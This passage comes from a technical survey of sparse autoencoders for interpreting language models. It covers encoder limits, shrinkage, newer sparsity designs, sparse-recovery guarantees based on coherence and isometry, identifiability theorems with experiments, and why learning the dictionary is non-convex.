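w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose at most two of the directions are present at a time. If the encoder takes the inner product of the input with each direction, the input w₁ gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), which ReLU turns into the correct code (1, 0, 0). The input w₁ + w₂ gives (0.5, 0.5, −1), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the correct code is (1, 1, 0). Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the code for w₁ + w₂ but changes the code for w₁ to (2, 0, 0). A solver that finds the code for each input separately gets both right, apart from a small error caused by the penalty.

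O'Neill and colleagues prove that no choice of weights avoids this. They consider N features in M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough that exact recovery is possible in principle, and inputs that contain up to K features, where K is at least 2. The proof starts with N inputs that contain one feature each. The encoder's values before ReLU form an N × N table with one row per input. Each diagonal entry must equal the strength of the feature present, and every other entry must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes it.

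When the first two inputs are added together, the encoder's values are the sum of the first two rows, because the encoder is linear up to this point. The first entry of the sum must equal the strength of feature 1, so the second row's first entry must be zero. The same argument applies to every other pair, so all the off-diagonal entries are zero and the table has rank N. But every input has passed through only M numbers, so the rank cannot exceed M. Therefore, no encoder can recover every code.

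This is a worst-case result about exact recovery of all possible codes. O'Neill and colleagues note that it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that such encoders recover most codes with high probability if the codes are random and training starts close to the right dictionary. Experiments are needed to measure how much the gap affects recovery.

Their basic experiment used synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered codes, after matching up the latents. When they supplied the true dictionary to test the encoding alone, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising each code individually scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises each code individually, scored more than 10% higher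 than the SAE. In a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the encoders trained directly on the true codes, and the gap between the standard encoder and those with a hidden layer was slightly bigger.

On GPT-2 small, with the same penalty constant, the encoder with a hidden layer had a lower normalised error than the standard SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and a sparser code (an L0 of 31.1 against 35.7). Each method learned its own dictionary, so better encoding may not account for all of the difference.

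A good encoder can't make up for a bad dictionary either. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data, froze their decoders and, for each input, solved the convex problem that the theorem covers. This barely improved the recovery of the true codes, even when the solver started from the SAE's own codes. With the true dictionary, the same solver recovered the codes almost perfectly, so the dictionary was the larger problem in their tests.

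Because of the gap, the number of active latents is also not guaranteed to stay within the bound of d. That bound applies to certain optimal codes, and the encoder does not enforce it. An untrained SAE with random weights and zero offsets has about half its latents active. If it has 24,576 latents, roughly 12,000 are active, which is sixteen times the bound for GPT-2 small.

### Shrinkage

Even an encoder that solved the convex problem perfectly would get the strengths of the features wrong. Consider a single latent whose column has length one, and an input that contains its direction with strength a. The objective is

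(a − z)² + λz

and the best value is z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty removes weak activations, which is its purpose, but it also takes λ/2 off every activation that survives. With λ = 1, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0, one of 0.6 becomes 0.1, and one of 3 becomes 2.5. The decoder cannot make up for this with longer columns, because their length is fixed.

The l1 penalty also reduces the activations of latents that remain active, an effect called shrinkage. O'Neill and colleagues trace the general effect to Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the lasso, and credit Wright and Sharkey with identifying it in SAEs. Because the penalty coefficient λ affects both which latents are active and how strongly they activate, raising it to lower L0 also increases shrinkage.

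Dead latents are a second problem. If the input to a latent's ReLU is negative on all the data, its gradient is zero and training cannot revive it. Chaudhry and colleagues connect this to the l1 problem. When two columns are nearly parallel, a slight turn of the activation can move most of the optimal code from one to the other. A single-layer encoder has difficulty following such abrupt changes, and some of its latents become dead.

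### What replaced the l1 penalty

The newer designs separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strengths.

Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to choose which latents are active and another to set their strengths. They keep an l1 penalty but apply it to the part that makes the choice. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k by construction. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another as long as the average is k. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0 and a strength of 0.6 stays 0.6.

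JumpReLU SAEs usually train with a penalty on L0 itself, which makes the problem nonconvex even when the dictionary is fixed. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one active latent, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has two, and a convex function could be at most one there. Finding the best code under a limit on L0 is NP-hard in general. The gradient of L0 is also zero almost everywhere, so JumpReLU SAEs have to train with an approximate gradient.

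The bound still holds without the l1 theorem. The argument that removes surplus atoms from an l1 solution also works for an L0 penalty, where each removal lowers the penalty. Every optimal code under an L0 penalty therefore has at most d active latents, whereas an l1 penalty guarantees this only for the extreme solutions.

By 2026, the large public collections of SAEs had mostly moved to these designs. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK. *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU with up to a million latents. Its penalty, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe it, is proportional to

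(L0 − L*)²

where L* is a target between 10 and 150. An SAE pays for falling below the target as well as for exceeding it. A separate term penalises latents that fire on too many inputs, so L0 and density each have their own control. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, also chose JumpReLU for their Qwen3 SAEs, with targets of 80 and 160.

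Research comparisons cover a wider range. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tests BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries so that each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the input without the remaining latents. The l1 penalty is also still in use. Chaudhry and colleagues propose a version that penalises consistently active latents less, to reduce shrinkage, and adds a small squared penalty. With fixed penalty weights and a frozen dictionary, the squared term guarantees a unique optimal code, which the plain l1 penalty does not.

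Dropping the l1 penalty can cause a problem that L0 doesn't measure. In the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan studied, a few extremely large values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one column that points along it, or with several tilted columns whose sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalize large coefficients, so it doesn't favor the single column. An l1 penalty does, because tilted columns of length one need coefficients with a larger sum to produce the same reconstruction.

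Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from five random starting points and looked at the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most. Only 6.4% of these had a close match in another run. After they added an l1 penalty to the TopK objective, 94.9% did. The penalty changed which latents the SAE learned but barely changed the number that fired (L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5). Removing the dominant direction before training also made the top latents much more reproducible, so l1 isn't the only remedy.

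### Each encoder presupposes a geometry

The choice of encoder also limits which concepts a single latent can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows this by treating the encoder's last step as a projection, which replaces a vector with the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries, and TopK further restricts it to vectors with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. SAE training then amounts to dictionary learning with the added constraint that the codes must come from the chosen type of encoder.

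The projection determines where in activation space a latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to a single concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires where its value is among the k largest. Hindupur and colleagues describe this region as a union of high-dimensional pyramids. This shape suits concepts that differ in angle.

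Suppose three concepts lie in a plane along rays at −30, 0 and 30 degrees, and each can occur at any strength. No ReLU latent can fire for the middle concept alone. The middle direction is a positive combination of the outer two, so a latent that is inactive on both of those at every strength is also inactive on the middle one. A TopK encoder with k = 1 can separate all three by giving each ray its own latent and picking the one closest in angle to the input.

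TopK has a different weakness, which is that it uses the same k for every input. Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. Hindupur and colleagues contrast the days of the week, which language models can arrange in a circle, with concepts such as truth that may need only one direction. If one concept needs one latent and another needs two, no single k suits both. ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number of active latents with the input.

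All three encoders fail on some arrangements of concepts. If three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, say 1, 2 and 3, no flat boundary can isolate the middle one. TopK without offsets cannot isolate it either, because rescaling the input does not change the ranking of the latents. Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data and on activations from real models, and found that the SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their encoder's assumptions. They also built SpaDE, an SAE for concepts that differ in dimension and have curved boundaries, which recovered some concepts that the other SAEs had missed. Two SAEs with the same L0 and similar reconstruction error can therefore find different concepts in the same activations.

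## When a sparse code picks out the right features

Premise 3 is that the atoms in a sparse code are the directions in which the network stores its features. This is easiest to test when we already know those directions. Suppose the columns of W are exactly the network's features, all of length one, and an activation is x = Wz for some sparse code z. Given x and W, does minimising the l1 norm recover z?

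The representer theorem does not establish when a sparse code picks out the right features, because it holds for wrong dictionaries as well as right ones. Guarantees that the solution is the true code z come from a separate theory, sparse recovery, which adds conditions on how similar the atoms are and how many are active. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) remark that publications in this field usually start from a given dictionary, and that success depends heavily on how well it fits the data.

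### The coherence guarantee

If two different codes z and z′ both reproduce x, their difference e = z − z′ satisfies We = 0, so the atoms weighted by e sum to zero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, so e must have at least that many nonzero entries. Two codes that each use fewer than half that many atoms differ in too few entries to both reproduce x. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, conclude that a code with an L0 below half the spark is the unique sparsest code that reproduces x.

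The four atoms (±0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, ±0.6, 0.8), which gave two equally good codes for the target (0, 0, 1.6), have a spark of 4. The guarantee therefore covers codes with one active atom. For this dictionary it cannot extend to codes with two, because the tied codes each use two atoms.

The spark is hard to compute, because it takes a search over subsets of atoms. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, takes only a comparison of all pairs. Call it γ. Donoho and Elad's condition is

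L0 < (1 + 1/γ)/2

If x has a code that meets the condition, that code is both the unique sparsest code and the unique code with the smallest l1 norm. Minimizing the l1 norm, which is a convex problem, then finds the sparsest code, even though finding it is NP-hard in general.

The proof for the l1 norm starts with the inner product of We = 0 and a single atom wᵢ. This gives eᵢ plus a weighted sum of the other entries of e equal to zero, where each weight is a cosine no larger than γ in size. So |eᵢ| is at most γ times the sum of the other absolute values, and no single entry can make up more than a share γ/(1 + γ) of the total Σ|eⱼ|. If z′ has an l1 norm no larger than that of z, the changes to the active latents of z must reduce the norm by at least as much as the changes elsewhere add to it. The active latents must then account for at least half of the total. Their combined share is at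 most L0 · γ/(1 + γ), which reaches one half only if L0 is at least (1 + 1/γ)/2. When L0 is below this level, every other code with the same reconstruction has a larger l1 norm than z.

l1 minimisation is not the only method with such a guarantee. Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, gives a single sufficient condition under which both l1 minimisation and a greedy method, which adds one atom at a time, recover the right code.

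### What it covers at the size of an SAE

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions cannot have a coherence of zero. For m atoms in d dimensions, the Welch bound says that the coherence is at least

√((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small have 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, so their mutual coherence is at least about 0.0355. Since (1 + 1/0.0355)/2 is about 14.6, the recovery guarantee covers at most 14 active latents, even for an ideal dictionary of this size. The average number of active latents (L0) in Bloom's SAEs was as high as 71.

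Real dictionaries are far from ideal. Chaudhry and colleagues measured the coherence of TopK SAEs and of their own l1 design. The table compares some of their measurements with the coherence of the ideal dictionary and of one with random directions.

| Dictionary | Atoms | Dimensions | Coherence | Active latents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, at the Welch bound | 24,576 | 768 | 0.0355 | 14 |
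| Random directions | 24,576 | 768 | about 0.21 | 2 |
| Weighted l1 and squared penalty, Llama 3.1 8B, L0 of 34.5 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.585 | 1 |
| TopK, Pythia 70M, L0 of 32 | 4,096 | 512 | 0.989 | 1 |
| TopK, Llama 3.1 8B, L0 of 32 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 1.000 | at most 1 |

Covering even two active latents requires a coherence below 1/3, and a single pair of near-duplicates among 131,072 atoms is enough to prevent that.

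Opposite atoms affect the formula in the same way as near-duplicates, because coherence ignores the sign of the cosine. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a finding by Zhu and others that trained dictionaries often contain an atom together with its near-opposite. For an SAE with non-negative codes, this is less serious than the formula suggests. If the dictionary contains both w and −w, the activation w has the code (1, 0) and also (1 + t, t) for any positive t, but the codes that use −w always have a larger l1 norm, so −w does not compete with w as a near-duplicate would.

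SAEs also leave some of the activation unexplained, and this noise makes the requirement stricter. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that a sparse enough code can still be recovered approximately. In the version for l1 minimisation that Bruckstein and colleagues quote, L0 must be below (1 + 1/γ)/4, which allows at most 7 active latents for the ideal dictionary. At 7, the guarantee still allows an error in the recovered code of almost ten times the length of the noise.

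### Which atoms the lasso keeps

Coherence takes no account of which atoms are active. The irrepresentable condition, which Peng Zhao and Bin Yu formulated for the lasso in 2006, considers one active set at a time. It uses scores like those in the duality proof of the representer theorem. Take the combination of active atoms whose inner product with each active atom is +1 or −1, matching the sign of that atom's coefficient. Its inner product with any other atom is that atom's score, and every inactive atom must have a score smaller than 1 in size. If A is the active set and s the list of signs, the condition is

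|wⱼᵀ W_A(W_AᵀW_A)⁻¹s| < 1 for every inactive atom wⱼ

Zhao and Yu's theorem is about the limit of many noisy measurements, whereas an activation has a fixed number of entries. But if the condition holds for a single activation without noise, a lasso with a small enough penalty keeps exactly the right atoms, with the right signs. If any inactive atom scores above 1, the lasso gets the atoms or the signs wrong however small the penalty is.

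Suppose a dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the true code uses only the first two, both with positive coefficients. The diagonal atom scores 1.41, so the lasso uses it too. If the two coefficients have opposite signs, the diagonal atom scores zero and the lasso recovers the true code. The lasso can therefore recover the same atoms in one activation and not in another.

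With one active atom, this condition fails only if another atom is exactly parallel to it. With two, a near-duplicate of one of them can be enough to break it. Suppose the two active atoms are perpendicular and have positive coefficients, and a third atom has a cosine of 0.99 with the first and 0.14 with the second. The third atom's score is 0.99 + 0.14 = 1.13, which is above the limit of 1. Chaudhry and colleagues write that the dictionaries of language models necessarily violate the condition. This is too strong as a claim about every active set, but it probably holds for many of the active sets that matter, because the SAEs they trained contain near-duplicates.

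### A unique code can still be the wrong one

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that ties like those in the earlier examples are exceptional. The lasso has a single solution whenever the atoms are in general position. This means that no line contains three of the atoms or their negatives, no plane contains four, and so on up to dimension d − 1, counting at most one from each pair of an atom and its negative. If the dictionary's entries come from a continuous probability distribution, the atoms are in general position with probability one, however many there are. The unique solution then has at most d active atoms, so the representer theorem's bound applies to the solution that any exact solver returns.

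Both tied examples violate general position. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) lie on one line, and the four atoms with third coordinate 0.8 lie in one plane. General position is sufficient but not necessary for a unique lasso solution. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient criterion, and includes a case in which the atoms are not in general position but every lasso solution is unique.

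Although a trained decoder isn't a random draw, exact ties in it would be a strange coincidence, so its lasso codes are probably unique, but they can still be wrong. Suppose we tilt the second pair of the four atoms slightly, to (0, ±0.59, 0.81). The second pair now reproduces (0, 0, 1.6) with an l1 norm of 1.98, compared with 2 for the first pair, so it is the only solution. If the network produced the activation by adding the first two features, l1 minimisation always returns two features that were not there.

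Tibshirani proves that when several lasso solutions tie, no atom has a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in another. But the solutions can differ in which atoms are active. In his example with ten atoms in five dimensions, one algorithm returned a solution with four active atoms and another returned one with three.

### Recovery beyond the guarantees

The coherence condition guarantees recovery even for the worst choice of active atoms, so it is stricter than most choices require. Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with a dictionary of 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covers only one active atom. For each level of sparsity, they drew 100 codes with random active sets and coefficients. Both l1 minimisation and the greedy method recovered the true code with up to 26 active atoms.

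Requiring codes to be non-negative can also help l1 minimisation recover the right features. Three atoms in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have a coherence of 0.5, so the guarantee again covers only one active atom. But l1 minimisation over non-negative codes also recovers every code with two active atoms. These atoms cancel only in equal amounts, so any other code for the same input must change all three coefficients by the same amount. Increasing them raises the l1 norm, and decreasing them makes the inactive coefficient negative.

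The small numbers in the table mean that we can't use coherence to certify that SAE codes are right, though they may still be right. Success with random active sets also doesn't guarantee success in language models, where related concepts tend to occur together and may well have similar directions. The irrepresentable condition is most likely to fail in those cases.

The restricted isometry property gives a stronger guarantee by looking at groups of atoms. It requires that for every code z with at most k nonzero entries,

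(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where δ is a number below 1. In other words, any k atoms are close to perpendicular. If it holds for groups of 2k atoms, two different codes with k active atoms each cannot produce the same activation, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and W does not send it to zero. For small enough δ, l1 minimisation also finds the code, and noise changes it only in proportion. Random dictionaries have this property, with high probability, for many more active atoms than coherence allows.

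The restricted isometry property is practically impossible to check for a particular SAE, because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096. It also doesn't help with near-duplicate atoms. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.99, the code with +1 on one and −1 on the other has a squared length of 2, but the vector it produces has a squared length of 0.02, so the property's constant δ must be at least 0.99.

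### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to bring a recovery guarantee to SAEs. They ask whether two SAEs trained independently on the same kind of data would learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They call this agreement a bare minimum, since two different accounts of the same mechanism can't both be correct. They don't ask whether an SAE finds the network's true features, which nobody can check without already knowing those features.

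Their impossibility theorem says that agreement on the dictionary is not enough. They construct a dictionary of unit-length atoms for which any continuous encoder with at most k active latents has a rival. The rival is also continuous, uses at most k latents and reconstructs equally well, but activates different latents on some inputs. The smallest case has k = 2 and the atoms

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, 0.89)

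The first two atoms can produce any point in the plane, and so can the last two. For the point (1, 1), the codes are 1 and 1 on the first pair or 0.75 and 0.75 on the second. Reconstruction error and L0 are the same for both, so both codes score equally under a TopK objective.

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. In the general construction, all the atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which would be an odd result for an SAE with k = 40 and 768-dimensional activations. The rival encoder may also need negative coefficients, which an ordinary TopK SAE does not allow. For example, the second pair needs coefficients of 1.49 and −0.75 to reproduce (1, 0). An l1 penalty would break the tie at (1, 1), where the norms are 2 and 1.49, but it is not guaranteed to favour the true pair.

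### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues get a positive result by relaxing the restricted isometry property. Their approximate version covers only combinations of latents that the data produce. For any two independent inputs, it requires the property's inequality to hold for codes that use only latents active on at least one of the two.

The theorem considers two SAEs with the same number of latents, k of them active on each input. If both meet the following conditions, their dictionaries and codes agree up to order, sign and an error that shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error:

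- The approximate restricted isometry property holds with some δ below 1.
- For every latent, there are two inputs whose active sets have that latent in common and no other. For every pair of latents, there are two inputs with no active latents in common, one activating the first latent and the other activating the second.
- The reconstruction error is below a fixed limit on every input, and the inputs have bounded length.
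- Among inputs with the same active latents, the coefficients vary in all k directions.
- The coefficients are the best ones for the chosen latents.

The proof considers the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the atoms of each set of k active latents. The isometry condition keeps the subspaces for different sets apart. Because both SAEs closely reconstruct the same varied inputs, each subspace of the first must nearly coincide with a subspace of the second. Two subspaces that share a single latent intersect only along that latent's direction, so the corresponding subspaces of the second SAE must intersect along nearly the same direction. This pairs the atoms of the two SAEs one to one, which implies that their codes match too.

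After the paper's acceptance, they formalised the main parts of the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. This showed that the original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, because the varied inputs also have to share an active set in the second SAE. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. The formalisation also showed that the last condition on the list and the clause about pairs of latents are unnecessary for the proof.

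The remaining conditions are still demanding, even with the relaxation to approximate isometry, because this property applies to the combined set of latents that fire on two independent inputs. Any two latents that ever fire can end up in the same set, so the property limits the cosine between every such pair to δ. An SAE with two live latents whose cosine is 0.99 again needs a δ of at least 0.99. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, found that constrained SAEs reduce the overlap between latents that fire together. In the simplest case, with a shared encoder and decoder matrix and no offsets, their theory implies that such latents are pushed towards being perpendicular. This helps with latents that fire on the same input, but the theorem also needs low overlap between latents that fire on different inputs.

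The condition on single shared latents excludes nested features. If a latent for dogs fires only when a latent for animals also fires, any two inputs that share the dog latent share the animal latent too.

The limit on the reconstruction error is the hardest to meet. It depends on δ, k and how varied the codes are, but for inputs of length 1 and k = 40 it is at most about 0.007. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, or a typical error of about 0.4, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them.

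If the theorem did apply, it would show that two SAEs agree but not that they are right. However, the argument only requires two decompositions of the same activations, and one of them could be the network's own. If the network's true features had as many atoms and active latents as the SAE and met the same conditions, the theorem would match the SAE's latents to them. This is perhaps the closest any guarantee comes to premise 3, but nobody knows whether the network's features meet those conditions.

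### The identifiable SAE in practice

Nelson and colleagues change the TopK SAE in three ways. First, the encoder keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, positive or negative, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. Zhu and others had already proposed this method, called AbsTopK. Second, a penalty on overlap among the 2k strongest latents for each input encourages the isometry condition. The model with these two changes is called an iSAE, or identifiable SAE. Third, the encoder takes five steps instead of one to narrow the amortisation gap. Adding this change gives iSAE-ME.

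They trained each type several times from different random starts, with 4,096 latents. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The real data were activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a language model, and from DINOv2, a vision model. They then matched the latents of two runs and measured the average cosine between matched atoms, the overlap of the active sets (latents active in both codes as a share of those active in either), and the distance between the codes relative to their length.

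| Data | SAE | Mean squared error | Atom similarity | Active-set overlap | Code distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.558 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
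| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

On synthetic data, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly reproducible even though its typical error, about 0.03, is several times the theorem's limit, so recovery again goes further than the theorem guarantees. The comparison with TopK is somewhat unfair because the synthetic codes take both signs. An SAE with only positive codes would need 8,192 latents to represent them, and TopK has 4,096. In the AbsTopK rows, the dictionaries agree closely, but the overlap between active sets is only 0.487. When the experimenters kept the same dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a greedy solver,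 the overlap rose to 0.914.

On Pythia, most of the gain in overlap between runs comes from allowing negative coefficients. Two TopK runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active latents (an overlap of 0.398), and AbsTopK raises this to about 31. Adding the penalty derived from the theory then lowers the overlap to 0.526, although it improves the codes that the greedy solver finds, from 0.398 to 0.472. On DINOv2, the penalty improves the SAE's own codes as well. The five-step encoder reconstructs best on both models, but its active sets are less reproducible than those of plain TopK. No variant beats TopK on both reconstruction and every measure of stability.

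The latents also picked out known concepts in Pythia about equally well under all four designs, with accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909. Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining instability comes from optimisation, since the five-step encoder can represent better solutions than training reliably finds.

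## What changes when the dictionary is learned

The recovery guarantees so far assume the dictionary W is known, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary from the same activations it decomposes. Premise 3 therefore also requires that the data determine a unique dictionary and that training find it.

### Two unknowns multiplied together

Let Z be the matrix of codes, with one column for each activation. The reconstruction is WZ. If W is fixed, WZ is linear in Z and the l1 problem is convex. If W is also unknown, the reconstruction multiplies entries of W by entries of Z, and the problem is no longer convex.

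A small example proves this. In a convex problem, the average of two optimal solutions is also optimal. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the task is to reconstruct both exactly using two unit-length atoms and the smallest possible l1 norm.

| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Code for (1, 0) | Code for (0, 1) | Squared error on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
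| Solution B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Solutions A and B are both optimal, because atoms of length one cannot reproduce a vector of length 1 with an l1 norm below 1. Their average has the same l1 norm but turns both activations into (0.5, 0.5). Stretching the averaged atoms back to length one doesn't help, since both still point along the diagonal. (With no limit on the number of atoms, a convex version of the problem does exist.)

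Renumbering an SAE's latents doesn't change its loss, so an SAE with 4,096 latents has 4,096! equivalent orderings. The constraint on the atoms' length already removes the other symmetry, scale. Neither symmetry matters for interpretation, because both leave the atoms' directions unchanged. Identifiability therefore only requires the data and the objective to determine the dictionary up to order and scale.

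The representer theorem applies only when the measurements depend linearly on the unknowns, so it does not apply to W and Z together. It still bounds the number of active latents for any fixed W, but the bound is the same for every dictionary, so the bound can't be used to choose between them.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved in 2006 that sparse data can determine a dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms, even when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. They assume that every data point uses exactly k atoms, where k is less than half the spark (the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms). They also assume that every possible set of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 data points, and that the data points have no accidental linear dependencies.

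The proof starts from the fact that all data points that use the same k atoms lie in one k-dimensional subspace. We can recognise such a subspace when it contains k + 1 data points, because k + 1 points would normally span k + 1 dimensions. The atoms are then the lines where these subspaces intersect. For example, five atoms in four dimensions, with two active at a time, give ten planes. Three points on each plane are enough, so 30 data points determine the dictionary.

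In 2015, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved that a single list of codes generates enough data to determine any dictionary in which no two k-sparse codes produce the same data point, up to the order and scaling of its atoms. If C is the number of possible active sets, the list has kC² codes. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, C is about 3 × 10⁹⁶, whereas SAEs train on billions of activations at most. The theorem doesn't show that this many data points are necessary, and far fewer may be enough. The assumption that every combination of atoms occurs is harder to avoid. Two features that always occur together, as in Zhao's example, violate it however much data there is.

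Gribonval and Schnass reduced the number of data points needed by assuming random sparse codes. They minimise the l1 norm of the codes subject to exact reconstruction, which is close to what an l1 SAE does. For K atoms, a number of data points proportional to K log K is typically enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum. But this result is for a basis, which has as many atoms as dimensions, and those atoms must be close enough to perpendicular. A local minimum also helps only if the search starts near it.

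Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright removed the need for a good starting point in 2012, again for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. Each row of Z lists one atom's coefficients across all data points. If W is square and invertible, every row of Z is a linear combination of the rows of the data matrix, and the rows of Z are the sparsest such combinations. Solving a series of convex l1 problems provably finds them, with high probability, if the codes are random and sparse enough. The method fails for an SAE's dictionary because the data matrix has only d rows, and their combinations can't include every row of a Z with more than d rows.

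In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first SAE training algorithm with theoretical recovery guarantees. For language models with up to 2 billion parameters, they use an improved empirical variant that sorts latents into groups and adjusts the encoder's offsets until each group fires at its target frequency. Their guarantee doesn't transfer to SAEs trained in other ways, but it shows that non-convexity alone doesn't rule out recovery.

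### What training can reach

Dictionary learning is biconvex, meaning that it is convex in either Z or W when the other is fixed. This requires letting the atoms have length at most one instead of exactly one, but the penalty still pushes them to full length. An algorithm can therefore alternate between solving a lasso problem for every code and a least-squares problem for the dictionary. Each step is a convex problem, and the loss never rises.

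The alternation can stop at a partial optimum, a point where changing either block alone doesn't lower the loss. For example, the loss (1 − wz)² has a partial optimum at w = z = 0. Changing only one variable keeps the product wz at 0 and the loss at 1, but setting both to 1 would reduce the loss to 0.

SAE training lacks even this structure, because an encoder computes the codes instead of leaving them as free variables. For example, with a single weight w, the loss (1 − ReLU(w))² is 1 for every negative w and falls to 0 at w = 1. This loss is not convex, and the latent is dead in the flat region where w is negative.

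Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much of the structure survives. They assume that each activation is a sum of true features with directions w₁, w₂ and so on, and that the features are very rare. They leave out the offsets and the l1 penalty. The loss is then approximately a sum over features that occur alone,

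Σ Mᵢ‖wᵢ − Wσ(Wₑwᵢ)‖²

where σ is the encoder's activation function, such as ReLU or TopK, and Mᵢ reflects how often feature i occurs alone and how strongly. Their main theorem divides the possible encoders into regions according to which features activate which latents. Within a region, the loss is biconvex in the encoder and decoder, and Tang and colleagues call this piecewise biconvexity. An l1 penalty would not disturb it, since within a region the penalty is a linear function of the encoder's weights.

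The paper then proves that bad partial optima are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that some latent gets two or more, there is a partial optimum with exactly that division and a positive loss. In the paper's example, two perpendicular features share one latent while a second latent is dead. The decoder outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both features, the total loss is 1, and every gradient is zero, although a loss of 0 is possible.

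This is weaker evidence of a trap than it may seem. In the example, the loss stays at 1 as the shared latent gradually turns towards the first feature. Once the shared latent no longer responds to the second feature, the dead latent can take that feature over and the loss falls. So the bad solution is on a plateau from which noisy training might reach a lower loss. Tang and colleagues say they have no guarantee about where gradient-based training ends up.

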